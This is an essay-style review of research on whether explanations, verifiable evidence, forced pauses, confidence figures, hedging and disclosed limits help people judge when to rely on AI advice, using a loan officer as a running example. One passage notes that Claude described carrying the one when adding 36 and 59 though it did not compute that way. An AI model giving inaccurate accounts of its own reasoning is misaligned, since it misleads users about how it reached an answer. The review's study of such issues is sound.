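Afroogh and colleagues list five assumptions behind research on explainable AI that they consider false, and one is that explanations can calibrate users' trust. They argue that explanations more often lead people to defer to a system, and that calibration needs safeguards which make users stop and check. (Such safeguards are a subject of their own.)

The loan officer could trust the model the right amount overall and still be bad at spotting its mistakes, like the doctor who overrules a model at random one time in ten. The model was right 80 times out of 100. She accepted 74 of the 100 predictions without explanations and 92 with explanations, so her overall trust went from slightly too low to clearly too high. If she had accepted only 50 at first, a similar increase might have brought her closer to 80. Explanations may therefore help people who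 trust a good model too little and harm people who already trust it enough.

The criticism holds up well as a claim about what usually happens when AI advice comes with an explanation. It fits the results of the experiments with beer reviews and logic questions, and of most recent experiments with language models. No synthesis so far shows that explanations generally make people better at rejecting wrong advice.

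But the claim that "explanations can calibrate trust" is literally true, because in some cases they do. They did with the mazes and probably with the book reviews. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of how people evaluate tutors' feedback, cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped participants recognise when an AI was wrong. LIME also helped non-experts pick the better of two text classifiers, although they were judging whole programs rather than single answers. In these cases people could check the explanation against something, such as the walls of the maze or their own understanding of the text.

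The criticism is also too narrow, because Afroogh and colleagues aim it at post hoc explanations of complex models and exempt models that people can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment with flats that had too many bathrooms suggests that readable models have the same problem. People who saw the model's actual weights, which are as faithful as an explanation can be, missed more of its mistakes than people who did not.

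How much an explanation helps the loan officer depends largely on what it lets her look up. If it mentions two missed payments and the file shows none, she has a good reason to reject the advice. If the file does show two, she knows the model used the right facts, but she must still judge for herself whether this borrower will repay.

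## What else helps people judge when to rely on a model?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide whether to follow advice only to the extent that it lets them check whether the advice is right. They think differences in what people can check account for the mixed results of research on explanations. The loan officer, for example, can look up missed payments in the borrower's file, but she can't look up whether he will repay.

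### Something to check

Computer scientists know many problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, like a route out of a large maze. One is colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Finding such a colouring may take an enormous number of attempts, but checking one only requires looking at each border.

A cited source can make the answer to a factual question just as easy to check. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says so. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. In another example, an AI wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, but a reader who looks only at the highlighted words will miss this.

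Nobody can check a reoffending score in this way, because the event lies in the future and depends partly on information that neither the judge nor the model can have. Loans have the same problem. Fok and Weld imagine two borrowers with identical files, one of whom repays while the other defaults. The model gives the same advice about both, so following it is right in one case and wrong in the other, and no explanation could have helped the loan officer tell the two apart. Fok and Weld would therefore judge her reliance by whether she had good reason to expect the model to do better than she would, not by how each case turned out. To meet that standard, she mainly needs to know how well the model performs and on which cases.

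Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people working with the AI always outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted them, and whether an explanation allows checking is partly a matter of opinion.

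Fok and Weld think that for a single decision, it matters more that people can check an explanation than that it is faithful, although faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do. If they are right, even an unfaithful explanation can help. Claude said it carried the one when it added 36 and 59. It didn't add them that way, but anyone can use that method to confirm that the sum is 95. Fok and Weld's view is reasonable for someone who only wants the right answer, but an applicant refused by a bank also wants to know how the bank treated him, and he can't learn that from an unfaithful explanation.

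Some explanations allow only a partial check of the AI's answer. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but there may still be another way out, so the person has to solve the maze themselves. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, seeing one route is little use, and Fok and Weld suspect people would need to see the routes to all three.

Checking an answer also has to take less work than doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. Their simulated AI picked the right exit 80 per cent of the time, and whenever it was wrong, its route crossed a wall. In the first study, all 340 participants saw the AI's answer, and half also saw its route highlighted in the maze. On grids of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares,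 seeing the route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On grids of 50 by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. A small maze takes about as long to solve as to check, so the route saves little effort.

The form of the explanation mattered too. People who got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") accepted wrong answers as often as people who got no explanation. The list contained the same information as the line but took longer to follow. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version. It is also hard to reproduce outside the laboratory, because a program that can detect its own mistake could have avoided making it. In a further study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent.

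Chatbots often link to sources so that readers can check their answers. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), experiments suggest that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can increase trust even when the sources barely support the answer. A link is useful as a check only if the reader opens it, and many readers may trust an answer simply because it has one.

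The trivia players had an easier time because the evidence was in the question in front of them. They dropped wrong answers more often when an explanation cited it. On one question that Gor and colleagues describe, one AI agreed with the players' guess with 95 per cent confidence. The other gave a different answer with 80 per cent confidence, but cited the text of the question. One player trusted that citation more, the team switched, and the new answer was right. The players were experts, and the better-argued answers may have come with easier questions, so this doesn't prove that the citations caused the switching.

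### Making people decide first

Doctors sometimes use checklists or compulsory pauses to interrupt a snap diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of the photographs, it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

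Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, with or without a confidence figure. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The table shows how people did at the first step, picking the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Decide first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, all photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
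| Right choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The designs that slowed people down helped them catch more of the AI's mistakes. But they hardly changed the overall score, so people must also have rejected more of its correct advice. On the photographs that the AI got wrong, people did far better without it. The three slower designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a pause or a button.

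It may have mattered that people could see the mistakes. If the AI's list of ingredients left out the rice, anyone who looked at the plate could see the rice. A pause gives people time to look, but it would help less for a loan officer who has nothing to check the AI's answer against.

Buçinca and colleagues found that people who trusted or liked the version they used tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. They also report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best against wrong advice, but the average ratings support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust at 3.91 with the immediate designs and 3.72 with the slower ones, and their wish to use the system often at 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was significant, though people did find the slower designs more complex.

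One reason for this is probably that thinking is tiring. Buçinca and colleagues compare their participants to students who prefer easy lessons but learn more from demanding ones. The correlation could also arise because people who trust an AI follow it even when it is wrong. In either case, a company that chooses a design by its customers' ratings could easily choose one with which customers catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

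The slower designs also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking got the whole task right, including picking the best replacement, 11 per cent of the time with these designs, up from 2 per cent. For other people, the rise from 3 to 6 per cent could be due to chance.

People who decide before seeing an AI's answer can become stubborn as well as careful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, everyone answered first, and each extra point of confidence in that answer lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42 per cent. Sticking with a confident first answer helps only if such answers are usually right. Many people must have stuck with wrong answers, because even after seeing the AI's answers they were right much less often than the AI usually is.

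### How sure the model is

Many systems show a confidence figure with their advice. A figure of 90 per cent is well calibrated if about nine in ten of the answers given that figure are right. Even a well-calibrated figure improves decisions only if the person has a better way to handle the doubtful cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues showed people a confidence score for each recommendation. People sensibly accepted more of the high-confidence recommendations, but their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. If the bank's model gives a low confidence figure for a self-employed applicant, this helps the loan officer only if she can find out more about him or pass the case to someone who can.

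Confidence scores are often poorly calibrated, especially across different systems. When players in the trivia tournament went by the AIs' confidence scores, they were right 52.3 per cent of the time. The scores weren't comparable between systems, so 93 per cent from one didn't necessarily mean its answer was more likely to be right than an answer another system scored at 87 per cent.

Language models can also express doubt in words, but their wording is an unreliable guide. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews evidence that they hedge too little and use hedging words inconsistently. In 2023 Harsha and colleagues found that models reported 94 per cent confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. Newer models may do better. In 2025 Jackson and colleagues found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was severe or the user sounded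 anxious, so a frightened patient might learn less about the odds than a calm one.

People notice when a model hedges. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes one study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, and another in which people performed better when the wording matched the real uncertainty than when it was too confident. However, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites evidence that hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. These results are compatible because hedging seems to make people more wary of any answer it accompanies. It therefore helps if the model hedges mostly when it is wrong, and otherwise only lowers reliance overall.

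In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people consistently said they wanted to know how confident an AI is, but they disagreed, sometimes flatly, about what "confidence" meant. In the accompanying experiment, confidence indicators for a chatbot had only small effects on trust. A wrong answer marked as high-confidence reduced trust more than a right answer marked as low-confidence, and the researchers take this as a reason to err on the side of caution. But a chatbot that marks every answer as doubtful doesn't help users tell reliable answers from unreliable ones.

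Showing people more detail about a model's uncertainty has not so far solved the problem of when to rely on it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with a language model more, and feel surer of their own answers, than marking it at the level of relations. People were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, but this difference was about the same at every level of detail. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people saw an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. Their average confidence in their decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively. They were more confident when the AI was more certain, so they had noticed how certain it was but gained little from the reasons for it.

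*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that professionals using a forecasting tool felt less confident in their decisions when it showed how uncertain its forecasts were. Their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did, so feeling less confident did not necessarily mean they made worse schedules. Earlier studies found that showing a range around a forecast made people more confident, so the effect may depend on the setting.

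### Known limits and past performance

Experienced photographers know that a camera's automatic exposure often fails in snow, so they set the exposure by hand there and leave it on automatic elsewhere. Fok and Weld use this example to show how knowing a machine's limits can be better than always trusting it or always ignoring it. Photographers can act on this knowledge because they can see when there is snow.

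Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether laypeople make similar use of a warning about a medical model in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. In October 2025 the researchers recruited 418 people in the UK, matched to the population by sex, age and region. Each person judged 15 predictions by a model for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. For each prediction, they saw a photograph of the skin, a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a reliability score based on how well the case matched the model's training data, and a saliency map. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was. The 10% of participants who best estimated the model's accuracy could earn an extra £1.50.

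Before they started, participants got one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the model was confident
- two examples in which it was unconfident
- one example of each
- one example of each, and a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, although the skin was the same

The researchers measured calibration by comparing people's ratings with six measures of the model's performance, such as the share of correct predictions. The group that saw the demonstration differed significantly from the group without examples on three of these measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. It also differed on estimated accuracy from the group that saw only confident examples. Examples without the demonstration did not clearly affect calibration, and none of the introductions reliably changed people's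 answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system.

Ventura and colleagues call the effect of disclosing limits reliable in their abstract but inconsistent in their discussion, and "inconsistent" seems more accurate. The difference wasn't significant in the cleanest comparison, which was with people who saw one example of each kind but no demonstration of the model's weakness. People who saw the demonstration also trusted the predictions about 6 points more than people who saw no examples, so learning about the weakness didn't make them warier. Perhaps people find it reassuring when a fault is disclosed. The warning was also hard to use, because someone looking at a photograph can't tell whether a slight rotation would have changed the prediction.

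The 15 cases people happened to see mattered much more than the introduction. There were five sets, and the model did better on some than on others. The set explained about 31 per cent of the variance in the calibration of people's trust in the predictions, and the introduction explained about 3 per cent more. Ventura and colleagues suggest that people noticed how good the predictions were. But the set explained only 6.4 per cent of the variance in the trust ratings themselves. If people give a rating of around 70 whatever they see, they will look well calibrated on a set where the model is right about 70 per cent of the time and badly calibrated on the others. Much of the 31 per cent may come from this.

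The researchers also did not find that people's trust became better calibrated as they worked through the cases, though they couldn't fit a reliable statistical model of calibration over time. It is not very surprising that they found no improvement, since participants never learned which predictions were right, and Kahneman and Klein thought good judgement depends on such feedback. The study can't show whether the saliency maps helped, because everyone saw them. It also collected ratings of trust rather than decisions about whether to follow the model's advice.

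*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a finding by Rechkemmer and Yin that people's acceptance of an AI's advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. The trivia players found out how their AI teammates performed as they played. When two AIs disagreed and one was right, the players picked the right one 27.1 per cent of the time at first and 75.0 per cent later.

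### Someone who sees only one decision

People already use similar aids with human experts. A patient may ask a second doctor, choose a surgeon by past results, or feel reassured when a family doctor admits that a rash is outside his expertise and refers the patient to a dermatologist. Most of the experiments gave people a series of cases, but a loan applicant usually sees a single decision, and a patient may use a diagnostic app only once.

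A second opinion can help people who have no experience with either adviser. The trivia players relied heavily on agreement between their two AIs. They switched to the right answer 82 per cent of the time when both AIs gave it, but only 45 per cent of the time when only one did. Agreement could also mislead them. When one AI repeated a mistake the players had already made and the other was right, they failed to switch to the right answer 64.5 per cent of the time. Two opinions may also come from the same source. The tournament's 16 AI systems drew on a much smaller number of language models, and if an applicant tries a second bank, it may buy its scores from the same company as the first.

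A record of a model's results is as useful to someone making one decision as to someone making many, but the person making one decision needs somebody else to compile it. Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the systems that pass. The patient with the app would then not have to judge a saliency map, though she would still need to know whether the tests included skin like hers.

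A statement about a model's limits can help with a single decision if it is specific enough to act on, such as a warning that the bank's score is unreliable for self-employed applicants. "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help, because it applies equally to everyone. Confidence figures are harder to use for a single decision. If a model gives an answer with 90 per cent confidence and the answer is wrong, this may be the one error expected in ten, or the figure may be worthless, and someone who sees only one answer can't tell which.

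Deciding first does little to help the applicant, who has no decision to make about his own loan. But he can check some of the facts behind the bank's decision more easily than the loan officer, who has only the file to go on. The file shows two missed payments, and he knows whether he missed them.
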